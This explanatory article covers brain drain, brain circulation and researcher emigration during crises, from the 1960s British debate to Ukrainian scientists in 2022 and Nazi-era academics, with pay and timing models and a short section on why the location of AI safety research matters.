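# Brain drain, brain circulation and where AI safety research is done when countries are in crisis

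## What do brain drain, brain circulation and return migration mean?

Brain drain is the lasting net loss of skilled people from a country through emigration. The term refers mostly to scientists, engineers and doctors, whose training is slow and expensive and whose skills other countries will readily pay for. Return migration is the movement of emigrants back to the country they left. Brain circulation is the repeated movement of skilled people, ideas and contacts between countries, so that both the home country (the one a researcher leaves) and the host country (the one that receives them) gain. Whether an exodus is drain or circulation depends a good deal on which people you count and for how long. People have argued over this since the term "brain drain" first appeared in British politics.

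### How the terms arose

In December 1961 Fred Peart, a Labour member of the British Parliament, complained of a "serious drain of scientific manpower". The junior minister for science replied that accurate figures were hard to get, but that immigration seemed to run at more than half the rate of emigration (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 5 December 1961). Bekhradnia and Sastry (2014), in *Migration of Academic Staff to and from the UK*, trace the phrase "brain drain" to the late 1950s. They think a report of early 1963 by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, first made it prominent.

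The Royal Society had lost nine of its Fellows to other countries in five years, and it surveyed more than 500 heads of university departments about who had emigrated. From their answers it estimated that about 60 university staff left for good each year, three times the rate of a decade earlier. Another 140 emigrants a year had recently finished their doctorates, equal to 12% of all new PhDs. Concern had grown slowly through the 1950s, but the Society's report set off a very public debate, according to *The Royal Society and the 'brain drain'* (Gregory, Balmer and Godwin, 2009).

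The minister for science, Lord Hailsham, answered within weeks, complaining that the Society had shown "only the debit side of the ledger" (Hansard, 27 February 1963). Of a little over 600 Fellows, some 64 had come to Britain from abroad. Sir Gordon Sutherland, who drew up the report, counted as a permanent emigrant by its criteria because he had once held a chair at the University of Michigan, though he was by then running a national laboratory in England. Hailsham did not dismiss the figures, however. He thought the exchange of scientists with most countries was healthy but that the exchange with the United States was one-sided, and he blamed American recruiters for it. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Commons that the estimates covered only gross emigration and that nobody could estimate how many good scientists had arrived (Hansard, 5 March 1963).

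The physicist G. O. Jones argued that this sort of accounting understated the loss, telling a reporter for Time's *Britain* that those who left were "always the most adventurous, energetic and gifted". Neither side could prove its case with the figures then available. Even in 1966 a government committee could give only rough totals for scientists and engineers. Between 1958 and 1963, some 3,000 to 4,000 left each year and 2,000 to 3,000 came in. The net loss was about 4,000 over the six years and never more than 5 per 1,000 of the workforce in any one year. Hansard for 20 December 1966 records Lord Windlesham reading these figures to the House of Lords, along with the committee's admission that it did not know whether the people gained were as good as the people lost.

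The Royal Society first counted arrivals in 1987, when it found 740 academic emigrants and 556 immigrants over ten years, a net loss of about 18 people a year. Once researchers counted people in both directions, Bekhradnia and Sastry write, "brain gain" entered the vocabulary. Economists have since also used the term more narrowly, for the idea that the chance of a job abroad may lead more people to train than ever leave. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this effect. Its clearest case is the Philippines. After the United States expanded nursing visas, 26,835 nurses left the Philippines for the United States between 2000 and 2006, while 113,775 new nurses qualified at home. Some of those would have trained anyway, but the studies compare periods before and after changes in visa policy and find a real increase. That increase took several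 years and required working colleges, however, and Batista and colleagues caution that most of the research concerns a few large middle-income countries and that fragile ones may fare differently.

AnnaLee Saxenian of the University of California at Berkeley, who studied immigrant engineers in Silicon Valley, popularised the term "brain circulation". Saxenian (2002), in *Brain Circulation*, describes Miin Wu, who came from Taiwan in the early 1970s, took a doctorate at Stanford and stayed because Taiwan had little use for his skills. By the late 1980s Taiwan's economy had improved enormously. Wu went back, founded the chip company Macronix in 1989, and kept a design centre in Silicon Valley from which he recruited managers. Her evidence comes more from business than from science, and Wu returned to a booming economy, whereas a country in ruins has much less to offer its emigrants.

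Saxenian also noticed that engineers who never went home acted as middlemen between firms in the two countries. On this view, the home country can use its diaspora's contacts without persuading anyone to return. Meyer (2001), in *Network approach versus brain drain*, argued for studying skilled migrants through such networks, which earlier research on their mobility had hardly done. After the Brexit referendum of 2016, the Royal Society's *International researcher mobility* pages described "brain circulation" as part of how science works.

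### One set of moves, several verdicts

Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers. Over some years 100 of them leave, 60 of those later return, and 30 foreign researchers arrive.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gross outflow | Everyone who leaves, as a share of the original workforce | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Return rate | Share of the leavers who are back home after a given number of years | 60 of 100, or 60% |
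| Stay rate | Share of a group of foreign researchers still in the host country after a given number of years | 40 of 100, or 40%, if all the leavers went to one country and none moved on to a third |
| Net flow | Arrivals, including returners, minus departures | 90 − 100 = −10, a loss of 1% |

A newspaper could correctly report that a tenth of the country's scientists had emigrated, and a minister could correctly reply that the workforce had shrunk by 1%. Some researchers combine departures and arrivals into a single index. In *Hubs and authorities of the scientific migration network*, Urbinati, Galimberti and Ruffo (2019) divide departures minus arrivals by departures plus arrivals, which gives 1 for a country that only loses people and −1 for one that only gains them. Here the index is 10/190, or about 0.05, which is close to balance. It would be the same if 10 people had left and 9 had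 arrived, so it doesn't show how much of the workforce moved. Urbinati and colleagues found the top and bottom of their ranking unreliable because countries with very few recorded moves filled both ends.

The date of the count matters as much as the formula. Before anyone has returned, the example country is down 70 people, or 7%. If the 100 left because of a war, the foreigners would probably not come and the emigrants might not dare return, in which case the net loss would be the full 10%. So a net flow near zero, like Russia's before 2022, is a poor guide to what will happen once arrivals stop.

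To illustrate Jones's objection, suppose the 1,000 researchers wrote 100 of the country's most influential papers each year, and the 40 who never return wrote 30 of those. The other 960 wrote 70. If the 30 newcomers are as productive as those 960, they add about 2, bringing the country's total to about 72. Its headcount has fallen by 1%, but its output of these papers has fallen by 28%. Economists call this kind of difference between leavers and stayers selection, and selection is positive when the leavers are more productive on average. Selection can also benefit a country, if the 30 arrivals are the exceptional ones.

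Averages also hide large differences in return rates between fields. Among physicists who took British doctorates between 1958 and 1963, 43% found their first job abroad and 37% were still abroad in 1966, so only about one in seven of those who left had come back. Among chemists who left, almost half had returned. Windlesham, who gave these figures to the House of Lords, believed they covered only British students, but when another peer asked whether they included foreign students who had gone home, he could not say for certain.

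### How researchers measure moves

The Royal Society's 1963 method of asking heads of department is easy and identifies well-known people who have left, but it relies on memory and on guesses, made when people leave, about who has gone for good. University staff records are more systematic, but in Britain many of them did not show where new staff had come from or where departing staff were going, so analysts had to fill the gaps with assumptions. Using such records for 1995 to 2003, Bekhradnia and Sastry found that about 1.4 academics arrived in the UK for every one who left. A study of publications for roughly the same years found a net loss among researchers who had published, but a net gain among the most highly cited. Bekhradnia and Sastry reconcile the three results by supposing that the surplus in the staff records consisted largely of young postdoctoral researchers who had not yet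 published, and that Britain lost researchers at the next stage of their careers but regained them, or attracted others, once they were well known. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it rather than observing it directly.

Publications are now the most common source of data on researchers' moves. Analysts collect all of an author's papers and look for changes in the country of the listed employer. Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues (2018), in *The many faces of mobility*, did this for nearly 16 million authors between 2008 and 2015. They found that only 3.7% had affiliations in more than one country. Nearly three-quarters of these were "travellers", who added a foreign affiliation and kept one in their country of origin. The rest were "migrants", who no longer had an affiliation there. "Origin" here means the country on a person's first paper, so a student from Chennai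 who first publishes as a doctoral candidate in Boston is counted as coming from the United States. The software that matches papers to authors tends to treat one East Asian author as two people, so their moves disappear from the data. The method also misses anyone who moves and stops publishing, which seems particularly likely for people fleeing war.

An alternative is to use the career histories that researchers enter on ORCID, a free registry that gives each member a permanent identifier. Ghirri, Mastropietro and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Researchers' Migration Patterns in Europe using Digital Trace Data*, extracted moves from the profiles of some 860,000 people with a job or degree course in Europe. These histories can include jobs that led to no publication. But membership is voluntary, and younger researchers are overrepresented. Coverage of Russia and much of Asia is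 also thin, which is why Ghirri and colleagues studied only Europe. Commercial sites such as LinkedIn cover more people who work at companies, but membership is voluntary there too. Someone fleeing a government also has good reason not to update a public profile.

To measure a stay rate, researchers need a known group of people and a way of finding them later. For the first American estimates, analysts used foreign PhD graduates' social security numbers to check tax records for who was still paying tax in the United States. Finn and Pennington (2018) explain in *Stay Rates of Foreign Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities, 2013* that fewer and fewer graduates gave their number. The graduation survey then stopped asking for it in full, so the estimates now come from a follow-up survey. The US government's science statistics office (NCSES, 2025) put the short-term rate at 73%. Of the 44,450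 people who earned science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas from 2017 to 2019, 32,650 were in the country about five years later. That is close to the 75% of 2016–19 graduates who had said they planned to stay (NCSES, *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas*, 2026). In computer and mathematical sciences, the rate was 75% after five years and, for an older group of graduates, 76% after ten (NCSES, *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas*, 2026). These rates do not cover foreigners who trained elsewhere and came to the United States to work.

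Visa statistics do cover them and come out quickly, but they count permission to enter. A visa holder may never come, may leave unrecorded, or may become a citizen and drop out of the figures.

The largest gap in most of these sources is industry. The British staff records cover only people on academic contracts. In publication data, a researcher who leaves a university in one country for a company in another that keeps its results secret will look like someone who has given up research. This matters far more for artificial intelligence than for a history of mathematics departments, because many leading AI researchers work for companies and counts of their international moves rely heavily on conference papers and LinkedIn.

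### Kinds of crisis

In 1963, when a questioner suggested that scientists had come to Britain in the 1930s for its better facilities, Macmillan answered that "special pressures" had brought them. Two of the eminent immigrants on Hailsham's list, Hans Krebs and Ernst Chain, had left Germany in 1933 because of the Nazis. People under such pressure leave for reasons other than pay, and the kind of pressure affects who leaves and whether they can return.

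Persecution targets people for their religion, descent or opinions. In April 1933, a German law removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, including both eminent professors and little-known assistants. Those it drove out could not expect to return while the regime lasted. War endangers everyone nearby, but governments at war often impose exit restrictions, rules that stop people from leaving, as Ukraine did in 2022 for most men between 18 and 60. The collapse of a state can instead make it easier to leave. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its borders were opening just as scientific salaries became nearly worthless. Scientists who left then were mostly free to come back, but their institutes could not pay them.

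A sudden cut in research funding or visas is milder, and can happen in a rich country at peace. Funding cuts affect natives and foreigners alike, while visa restrictions affect foreigners, so the host country loses people and their return migration may be involuntary. ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) that tighter visa rules and high fees for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, were pushing new science and engineering PhDs to leave. Chinese citizens made up 37% of new PhDs in these fields on temporary visas in 2023. ITIF campaigns for keeping such graduates, and its argument is about pressure to leave, not the number who have left. Real crises also combine these types. Russians who left in 2022 were escaping a war their own government had started, and some of them also feared arrest or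 conscription.

### Why location might matter for AI safety

AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (making a system pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and governance (the rules and institutions that constrain developers). Few people do this work, and a small number of companies, institutes and universities in a handful of countries employ most of them. A crisis in one of those countries could therefore affect a large part of the field at once, and the departure of a few dozen people might matter more than national net flows suggest. Where the work is done also determines which country's visa rules, secrecy laws and courts apply to it, and which government can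 easily call on the researchers for advice. Much of the technical research needs access to the most capable models and to compute, the chips and data centres that run them. Researchers who emigrate can take their knowledge and contacts with them, but not the models, which belong to their employer.

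## Which scientists leave a country in crisis, and which stay?

Economists usually start with pay. Their standard model takes its name from A. D. Roy, who in 1951 described how workers sort themselves between occupations, and George Borjas, who applied the same reasoning to migrants in 1987. Give each person a level of skill, s, with the average set at zero, and suppose that

- log pay at home is m0 + d0·s,
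- log pay abroad is m1 + d1·s,
- moving costs c, in the same units.

Here m0 and m1 are what a worker of average skill earns in each country, and d0 and d1 are how much each extra unit of skill adds. Logarithms turn differences in pay into percentages, so that a gap of 0.1 is about 10% and a gap of 0.7 is about double. A person leaves when

(m1 − m0 − c) + (d1 − d0)·s > 0.

The term m1 − m0 − c is the gain from moving for someone of average skill. It is the same for everyone, so it mainly affects how many people leave, while d1 − d0 determines which people leave. If skill pays better abroad, the gain from moving rises with s and the most skilled leave. If skill pays better at home, the least skilled leave, even if average pay is much higher abroad.

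Suppose moving abroad would double an average worker's pay, a gain of about 0.7 in log pay, but people move only if they would gain more than 1.0. The average worker then stays. Suppose also that each standard deviation of skill adds 0.5 to log pay abroad and 0.2 at home. A worker whose skill is s standard deviations above average would gain 0.7 + 0.3s by moving, which is more than 1.0 only if s is greater than 1. If skill follows a bell curve, about 16% of workers are above that level, and they leave. If each standard deviation instead added 0.2 abroad and 0.5 at home, the least skilled 16% would leave.

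A crisis gives people less to lose by leaving. If it cuts c to 0.7, half the workforce leaves, whichever country pays better for skill. If the foreign country pays better, the average leaver's skill falls from 1.5 standard deviations above the mean to 0.8 above it. If the home country pays better, the average rises from 1.5 below to 0.8 below. A general push to leave therefore makes emigrants more closely resemble the population they came from, and whether selection gets better or worse depends on who was leaving before.

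The end of the Soviet Union allowed economists to test the basic model. In *Immigrant selection before and after communism*, Ganguli (2018) found that people who left Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria for the United States were more skilled than those who stayed, while those who left for Greece and Spain were less skilled. This is roughly what one would expect if skill earns a higher return in the United States than in southern Europe.

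### Persecution and the comforts of home

Pay alone doesn't explain who left much of the Communist bloc, however. *Persecution and Migrant Self-Selection* (Abramitzky, Baseler and Sin, 2023) combined census records from origin and destination countries and found that in Poland, Hungary and Romania, people with university-level degrees were less likely to emigrate than people with shorter qualifications taken after school. Pay differences would predict the opposite, because education raised wages more in the West. In the 1980s an extra year of schooling raised wages by about 9% in the United States and 8% in West Germany, but by only 2% in Poland. Five more years of education would therefore have added about 40% to a Pole's gain from moving to America.

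Their explanation is that people like living in their own country, and that the better-off can afford to indulge the preference. Someone with earning power H who stays gets log(H) + A, where A is the value of everything they enjoy at home besides income. Someone who leaves gets log(H + P), where P is the extra pay. A little algebra shows that a person leaves when

H ≤ P / (e^A − 1).

Say that P is $20,000 a year and A is 0.5, which makes living at home worth as much as a 65% pay rise. Anyone earning less than about $31,000 leaves. A professor on $60,000 stays, because an extra $20,000 is only a third more. Suppose the state then begins to harass the professor's ethnic group and A falls to 0.2, the equivalent of a 22% rise. The threshold goes up to about $90,000 and the professor leaves too. If A falls to zero, everyone who can leave does. Persecution can therefore drive out educated people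 without singling them out, by spoiling the comforts that kept them at home.

The result depends heavily on P being a fixed sum. If foreign pay is instead a fixed multiple of home pay, H drops out of the condition and persecution drives out people of all skill levels alike. If the multiple rises with skill, the most skilled were already leaving, and persecution adds less skilled people to the flow. Abramitzky and colleagues accept that their prediction can reverse this way. They also expect a reversal after a revolution against educated elites, like the Russian Revolution, because the educated then have the least to enjoy at home.

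To see which case applied to the Communist bloc, they used censuses from Germany, Israel and the United States, which together took about 90% of its emigrants from 1989 to 2000. They compared people who arrived between 1987 and 1992 with people who arrived from 1993 on. In the first period, the borders were opening and most of those leaving were refugees or members of ethnic minorities. In the second, Germany had closed its asylum route and most were moving for work. Leaving was fairly easy in both periods, so the main difference was the motive.

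The later arrivals were less educated. Relative to West European immigrants of the same years, the drop was 0.8 years of schooling in Germany, 0.5 in the United States and 1.2 in Israel. In the United States they were also 10 percentage points less likely to speak English well, and their incomes were about a fifth lower there and in Israel. German and American immigration rules had meanwhile become more favourable to skilled immigrants, which should have had the opposite effect.

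That comparison can't show that persecution caused the difference, because much else changed around 1993. A more direct test is to look at Jews and ethnic Germans, whom Communist governments had persecuted for decades. If the explanation is right, graduates in these groups should have been less reluctant to leave than other graduates.

| Emigration rate of graduates, as a share of the rate for the next level of education down | Romania | Russia |
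|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 64% | 76% |
| Ethnic Germans | 93% | 98% |
| Jews | 81% | 100% |

They were, and not simply because persecuted groups were better educated. Soviet Jews were, but ethnic Germans were among the least educated people in the Soviet Union, and the main results hold without the Jewish emigrants.

The weakness of this evidence is that a census records ethnicity, not persecution. Jews and ethnic Germans also had another country that would give them citizenship, which may have mattered more to a doctor than to a labourer. And most other studies have found refugees less positively selected than economic migrants, as Abramitzky and colleagues acknowledge. One exception is research on people who fled conflicts and came to Europe in 2015 and 2016. Persecution can evidently make highly educated people especially likely to leave, but the evidence is too mixed to assume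 that it usually does.

### Scientists after the Soviet collapse

In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli studied more than 15,000 Russian scientists who were publishing in the top Soviet journals just before the Soviet Union collapsed. Those who emigrated were younger than those who stayed, more likely to be men, and among the more productive scientists.

This seems to conflict with the census figures, in which Russian graduates as a whole were the least likely to leave. The most likely reason is that scientific skills are unusually easy to use abroad. A mathematician could do the same work in Boston as in Novosibirsk, whereas a Soviet-trained lawyer or schoolteacher had to start almost from scratch. Foreign universities could also judge scientists by their published papers before offering them a job, and had no reason to hire a mediocre scientist they didn't know. In terms of the model,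 d1 was high for scientists, and d0 had collapsed along with their salaries. Productive scientists probably also had more professional contacts abroad.

Age also fits the pay model, because a 30-year-old has far longer than a 60-year-old to earn back the cost of moving. Older scientists are also more likely to have a house, a laboratory and parents who need care. The larger share of men is harder to interpret. It could reflect family duties, the mix of fields, or whom foreign departments chose to hire. The pattern is not universal, since about three-quarters of the Ukrainian scientists who fled in 2022 were women.

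### Ukrainian scientists in 2022

Between 21 September and 8 December 2022, researchers surveyed 2,559 scientists who had been working in Ukraine when Russia's full-scale invasion began that February. They emailed 6,996 randomly selected authors of recent papers, about 19% of whom replied, and found the other respondents through universities, social media and a mailing list compiled by Ukrainian colleagues. They excluded anyone who had spent less than three hours a week on research before the war, and weighted the answers to match the known make-up of Ukrainian science. Weighting can't correct for everything, though, and scientists who were in bombed cities or had given up science altogether were probably less likely to answer.

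One survey put the share of scientists who had left the country at an estimated 18.5%. Other surveys that year put it at 12 to 15%, while in a count of publications, only about 5% of the most prolific scientists had begun to publish from a foreign institution. The last figure is bound to be too low so soon after the invasion, since papers take a long time to appear.

Ukrainian scientists left at a rate of 18.5%, almost the same as the population as a whole. In peacetime, visa rules favour highly skilled people, but in 2022 Europe admitted Ukrainians regardless of skill, so scientists lost that advantage. Among scientists, the more qualified and active were clearly more likely to leave. Other things being equal, the probability of leaving was 8 percentage points higher for those who had spent more than 20 hours a week on research, 11 points higher for holders of the highest degrees, and 12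 points higher for the most prolific tenth.

Surprisingly, scientists from the east and south of Ukraine, nearest the fighting, were no more likely than others to have left the country, though they were more likely to have left research. They may have moved to safer regions within Ukraine instead of going abroad, as about a fifth of all the scientists who stayed in the country had done.

Only 14% of the scientists who left Ukraine had a long-term academic post in their host country. About 58% had an affiliation with a foreign university or public research institute, or were about to get one. Most of these had a contract, most commonly a scholarship, but only about a quarter of the contracts ran for more than a year. Although Ukraine's most active researchers were the most likely to leave the country, emigrants were 17 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to have left academia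 or research.

Many scientists who stayed also struggled to keep working. About 15% of the stayers had left academia. Others kept their posts but did hardly any research, and nearly a fifth of all stayers reported doing less than three hours a week. Almost a quarter had lost access to something essential to their work, and a fifth could no longer get into their institute at its original address. The researchers guessed that half of the stayers who had dropped out of science would never return. Adding the emigrants who did not expect to come back, they put Ukraine's permanent loss at about 7% of its scientists, much less than the 18.5% who had left the country.

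### How Ukraine's exit restriction shaped the outflow

Most Ukrainian men could not freely choose whether to leave. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, President Zelenskyy declared martial law, which brought a ban on leaving the country for almost all men aged 18 to 60, according to the Danish Immigration Service's *Ukraine* (2023). The border rules exempted men with disabilities, single fathers and fathers of three or more children, and allowed male scientists to make short trips for conferences and joint research.

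These exemptions made a visible difference. Women were about 74% of the scientists who left, compared with about 85% of Ukrainian refugees in general. Women already made up 55% of Ukraine's scientists, so the ban accounts for only part of the imbalance among those who left. After adjustment for other characteristics, women were only 5 percentage points more likely than men to have left, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Some of the men had presumably left on a permitted trip and not returned, and others crossed illegally.

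In August 2025 Ukraine began letting men aged 18 to 22 leave the country, according to UNHCR's *Border Monitoring Snapshot August 2025* (2025). The prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said the aim was for Ukrainians to keep "as many ties with Ukraine as possible", according to Rzheutska (2025), in *Will young Ukrainians return with borders open again?* The new rule gave families less reason to send sons abroad before they turned 18. A physics undergraduate may now leave, but the 35-year-old man who teaches him still needs an exemption. Parliament has since extended martial law until 29 January 2027, according to Костенко (2026), in *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію ще на 90 днів*.

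A ban like Ukraine's applies to people of a particular sex and age. The Communist bloc's exit restrictions applied to nearly everyone, and getting around them took money, connections or skill with paperwork. Abramitzky and colleagues found that after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, emigrants who reached West Germany from other Communist countries had one to two years more education than those who came before, relative to West European immigrants. When the borders reopened in the late 1980s, the average education of new arrivals fell by 0.6 to 0.8 years in Germany and the United States, but rose in Israel. Romania and Czechoslovakia had tried to prevent the loss of educated people by charging emigrants for their schooling. Overall, a closed border seems to reduce the number of emigrants enormously but change their average education only modestly.

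### Why most people stay

Most of Ukraine's scientists would probably have stayed even if the border had been open. The exit ban did not apply to women, and the survey's figures imply that roughly three-quarters of female scientists were still in the country in autumn 2022.

One reason scientists stay is that leaving may end their research careers. Kozminski University's *Scientists in wartime* reports that 389 Ukrainian scientists, surveyed in February and March 2023, rated their chances of finding work abroad that suited their profession at 4.9 out of 10 on average. If the war dragged on, they were fairly willing to change field (5.4) and even more willing to give up research (6.5). Respondents who had already moved were safer but faced new problems, such as getting foreign institutions to recognise their record or finding a team with money for equipment. Those who stayed kept their colleagues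 and their research plans, and many felt responsible for their institutions' survival.

Family and language also keep people from leaving. Specialists on the Soviet Union had expected more people to emigrate once the borders opened, and the demographer Mikhail Denisenko argues that they underestimated how strongly people were attached to their native language and to family and friends at home. Among the Communist-bloc immigrants German surveys had reached by 1991, only about one in seven still had a spouse or child in their country of origin. Families had mostly moved together, and presumably when one member couldn't or wouldn't go, the others often stayed.

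Property has a more complicated effect. In *Emigration during Turbulent Times*, Luo, Yang and Olken (2024) studied 2,871 businesses operating in Shanghai's foreign-run districts in July 1937, just before Japan attacked the city. They matched names against company registers and found that 365 (12.7%) later moved to Hong Kong and another 51 to Taiwan. Most of the moves to Hong Kong appear in the records just after the Second World War, when civil war in China had made a Communist government a real possibility.

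The firms whose land had gained most in value were the most likely to leave, and they could sell that land to pay for a new start. Luo and colleagues compared firms on the same street that had arrived in different decades, so some had seen a longer or faster rise in prices than their neighbours. Firms in the top tenth of gains were nearly 13 percentage points more likely to move than those in the bottom tenth, a difference as large as the average rate of moving for all firms.

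Having to rebuild did hold firms back. In August and October 1937, several bombs fell on the foreign districts, apparently by accident. Firms within 200 metres of a bomb were 3.5 percentage points more likely to move to Hong Kong than firms 200 to 500 metres away, an increase of about a quarter. A bombed firm had to pay for new premises wherever it went, so staying had lost its main advantage. Finance companies also left more readily than manufacturers, which had machinery to abandon. Much the same should apply to scientists. A chemist who leaves has to replace a laboratory, while a mathematician, or one of the software developers who left Russia in 2022, needs little more than a laptop.

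Other firms hoped to keep operating in Shanghai. In 1951, two years after the Communists took the city, the New Asia Hotel company was still preparing to reopen there. Millington Ltd. wrote in 1948 and 1949 that it wished to keep its Shanghai branch, and it operated there until the state took control of its office in 1953. These hopes weren't foolish at the time, since a Communist government might not have nationalised businesses, but by 1956 it had taken over all private business. About 15% of the firms that had stayed in Shanghai survived in any form to 1960, compared with 54% of those that had moved to Hong Kong. Stronger firms may have been more likely to move, which would exaggerate the benefit of moving. But when Luo and colleagues looked only at moves that the bombing had prompted, they still found that leaving added more than four decades to a firm's life.

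Researchers used 2.45 million property sales to estimate recent emigration from Hong Kong. They counted a household as gone if it had sold every home it owned and bought no other. By this measure, 1.87% of households left between 2015 and 2020, a period that included the 2019 protests and the national security law that ended them. The method misses renters, who are nearly half the population, and people who left but kept a flat. The data also stop just as departures were growing. Over 100,000 residents applied to move to Britain in the first year of a visa scheme that opened in 2021.

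Households whose homes had gained most in value were again more likely to leave, and so were those in districts where unemployment had risen. Both effects were stronger in districts that voted for the pro-democracy camp and in years when residents felt less free. Among people who had political reasons to leave, money helped determine who did. Emigrants also sold their homes for about 2% less than similar homes fetched at the time, in exchange for leaving quickly.

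### When to go

Luo and colleagues treat leaving as a single decision, made with some idea of how likely the worst outcome is. They also point out that people may have only a short time in which to leave, so timing matters too. A scientist who leaves early gives up a home and a career for nothing if the crisis passes, but one who waits too long can no longer get out.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Leaving costs C whenever it happens, and being trapped costs L, which is larger. Each year the exit closes with chance p, and the crisis passes with chance q, in which case staying has cost nothing. Compare leaving today, at a cost of C, with waiting a year and then leaving if it is still both necessary and possible. The expected cost of waiting is

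pL + q·0 + (1 − p − q)C.

This is less than C only if

p(L − C) < qC.

The left side is the extra loss from being trapped, times its chance. The right side is the loss avoided if the crisis passes, times its chance. Suppose being trapped is ten times as bad as leaving (C = 1, L = 10) and the crisis has a 30% chance of ending each year (q = 0.3). Waiting is then better only if 9p is less than 0.3, so any risk of closure above 3.3% a year favours leaving now, even though at that threshold the crisis is nine times as likely to end in a given year as the exit is to close.

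| Cost of leaving (C) | Cost of being trapped (L) | Yearly chance that the crisis passes (q) | Go now if the yearly chance of closure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 12.9% |

The bottom row could represent a professor with a family, a house and a laboratory, and the top row could represent that professor's unmarried postdoc. They face the same danger, but if both put the risk of closure at 8% a year, the postdoc should leave and the professor should stay. This may partly explain why Ganguli's emigrants were young.

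Since p and q never change in this model, anyone who is right to wait this year will be right to wait next year, and will keep waiting until either the crisis ends or the exit closes. The chance that the exit closes first is p/(p + q), and the rule amounts to staying if that chance is less than C/L. With a closing risk of 3% a year, just under the threshold, about one in eleven of those who correctly decide to wait will end up trapped. Being trapped therefore doesn't show that someone ignored the warnings. Some of Shanghai's firms surely did ignore them, but others may have made a reasonable bet and lost, and we can't tell which from survival rates.

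The biggest simplification is assuming that people know p and q. They have to guess, and the two tend to move together, because a worsening crisis is both less likely to pass and more likely to end in a closed border. If half of all closures came with enough notice for people to get out first, the threshold in the main example would double to 6.7%. Ukrainian men had no such notice, because the ban on their leaving came on the day of the invasion. Host countries can also stop admitting people. In 1993 Germany in effect ended asylum for people from Eastern Europe, who by then were free to leave home.

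The model also leaves out any harm done by the years of waiting themselves. Someone who spends them under bombardment, or without a salary, loses a further k each year, and waiting is then worthwhile only if k + p(L − C) < qC. In the main example, a k of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 3.3% to 2.2%, and with a k of 0.3 waiting is never worthwhile. For a person who feels that their students or their country need them, k might be negative. Some of the Ukrainian scientists who stayed did so to help the army, and one had enlisted as a specialist in genetic fingerprinting.

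Finally, the model allows only two choices, to go or to stay, but people often choose something in between. Some send their children ahead, or take a year's fellowship abroad and keep their post at home. Another survey in 2022, of about 600 Ukrainian scientists abroad, found that most were still working for their Ukrainian institution, often for reduced pay or none.

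## How do fleeing scientists end up where they do?

A scientist who has decided to leave needs a country that will admit them and, to continue doing research, an employer there. The best evidence on how people find both comes from Jewish academics in Nazi Germany. In 1933 the new government suspended Richard Courant, a leading mathematician at Göttingen. He spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He had trouble getting a permanent post himself, but he received dozens of letters asking for his help. He found a temporary position at Cambridge for Fritz John, a younger mathematician, then a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York.

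To measure how much such contacts mattered, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues reconstructed the careers of 1,370 academics who had at least one Jewish grandparent and had been dismissed by the Nazis (*Persecution and Escape*, 2024). They could follow 1,327 of them up to 1945. By the start of 1939, 74% had emigrated, compared with 31% of all German Jews. Germany did not formally ban Jews from leaving until October 1941, though it confiscated emigrants' property, so the main difficulty was finding somewhere to go.

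### Isolating the effect of a contact

For each academic, Becker and colleagues counted the Jewish academics who had worked in the same subject and city between January 1929 and January 1933 and had left Germany by January 1935. The average academic had 11 such contacts. They had worked together before Hitler came to power, so nobody could have made these contacts in order to escape. By 1945, 83% of the 58 mathematicians with at least one such contact had emigrated, compared with half of the ten who had none.

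That comparison proves little, because a mathematician at Göttingen had more colleagues than one at a small university and probably had better prospects. The study therefore compares people from the same department who had overlapped with different colleagues. Stefan Cohn-Vossen, for example, moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930 and was later among the early émigrés. Mathematicians who were at Göttingen before he left had one more early émigré among their contacts than those who arrived afterwards.

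Even so, an academic whom several departments had wanted would have met more future émigrés and might have found a foreign job anyway. The economists therefore needed something that sent a person's colleagues abroad early for reasons unconnected with that person. They used the civil service law of April 1933, which exempted Jews from dismissal if they had been civil servants since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Officials applied the exemptions strictly, so a doctor who had served in a field hospital did not qualify. Most of the exempted academics kept their posts until after the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935, and they were much less likely to have emigrated by the start of that year. How many of an academic's colleagues left early therefore depended partly on what those colleagues had done in the war.

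When ten more of a person's colleagues lost their posts early, the person had about six more early émigrés among their contacts. The estimates imply that the person's own chance of emigrating by 1939 also rose by about 3 percentage points. If the dismissals affected the person only by sending colleagues abroad, six contacts abroad raised that chance by 3 points, and ten raised it by 5. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. A simpler comparison that ignores the dismissals gives nearly the same answer, 5.3 points. Having worked abroad before 1933 made about as much difference as ten contacts abroad. Among people still in Germany at the start of 1935, fewer than half of whom emigrated by 1939, ten contacts abroad raised the chance by 14 points, but that figure is less reliable because staying until 1935 was partly a choice.

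The estimate would be wrong if the dismissals also pushed people out in some other way, such as by frightening them. Becker and colleagues reply that every Jewish academic already knew about the law, and that newspapers printed new lists of suspended lecturers almost daily. This isn't wholly convincing, because watching a colleague lose his job is surely more alarming than reading about it. But fear alone would not explain why people went to the same countries as their colleagues.

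| Ten more early émigrés among a person's contacts | Chance of emigrating to the US or UK by 1939 | Chance of emigrating elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts who went to the US or UK | +43 points | −30 points | +13 points |
| Contacts who went elsewhere | −36 points | +33 points | −2 points |

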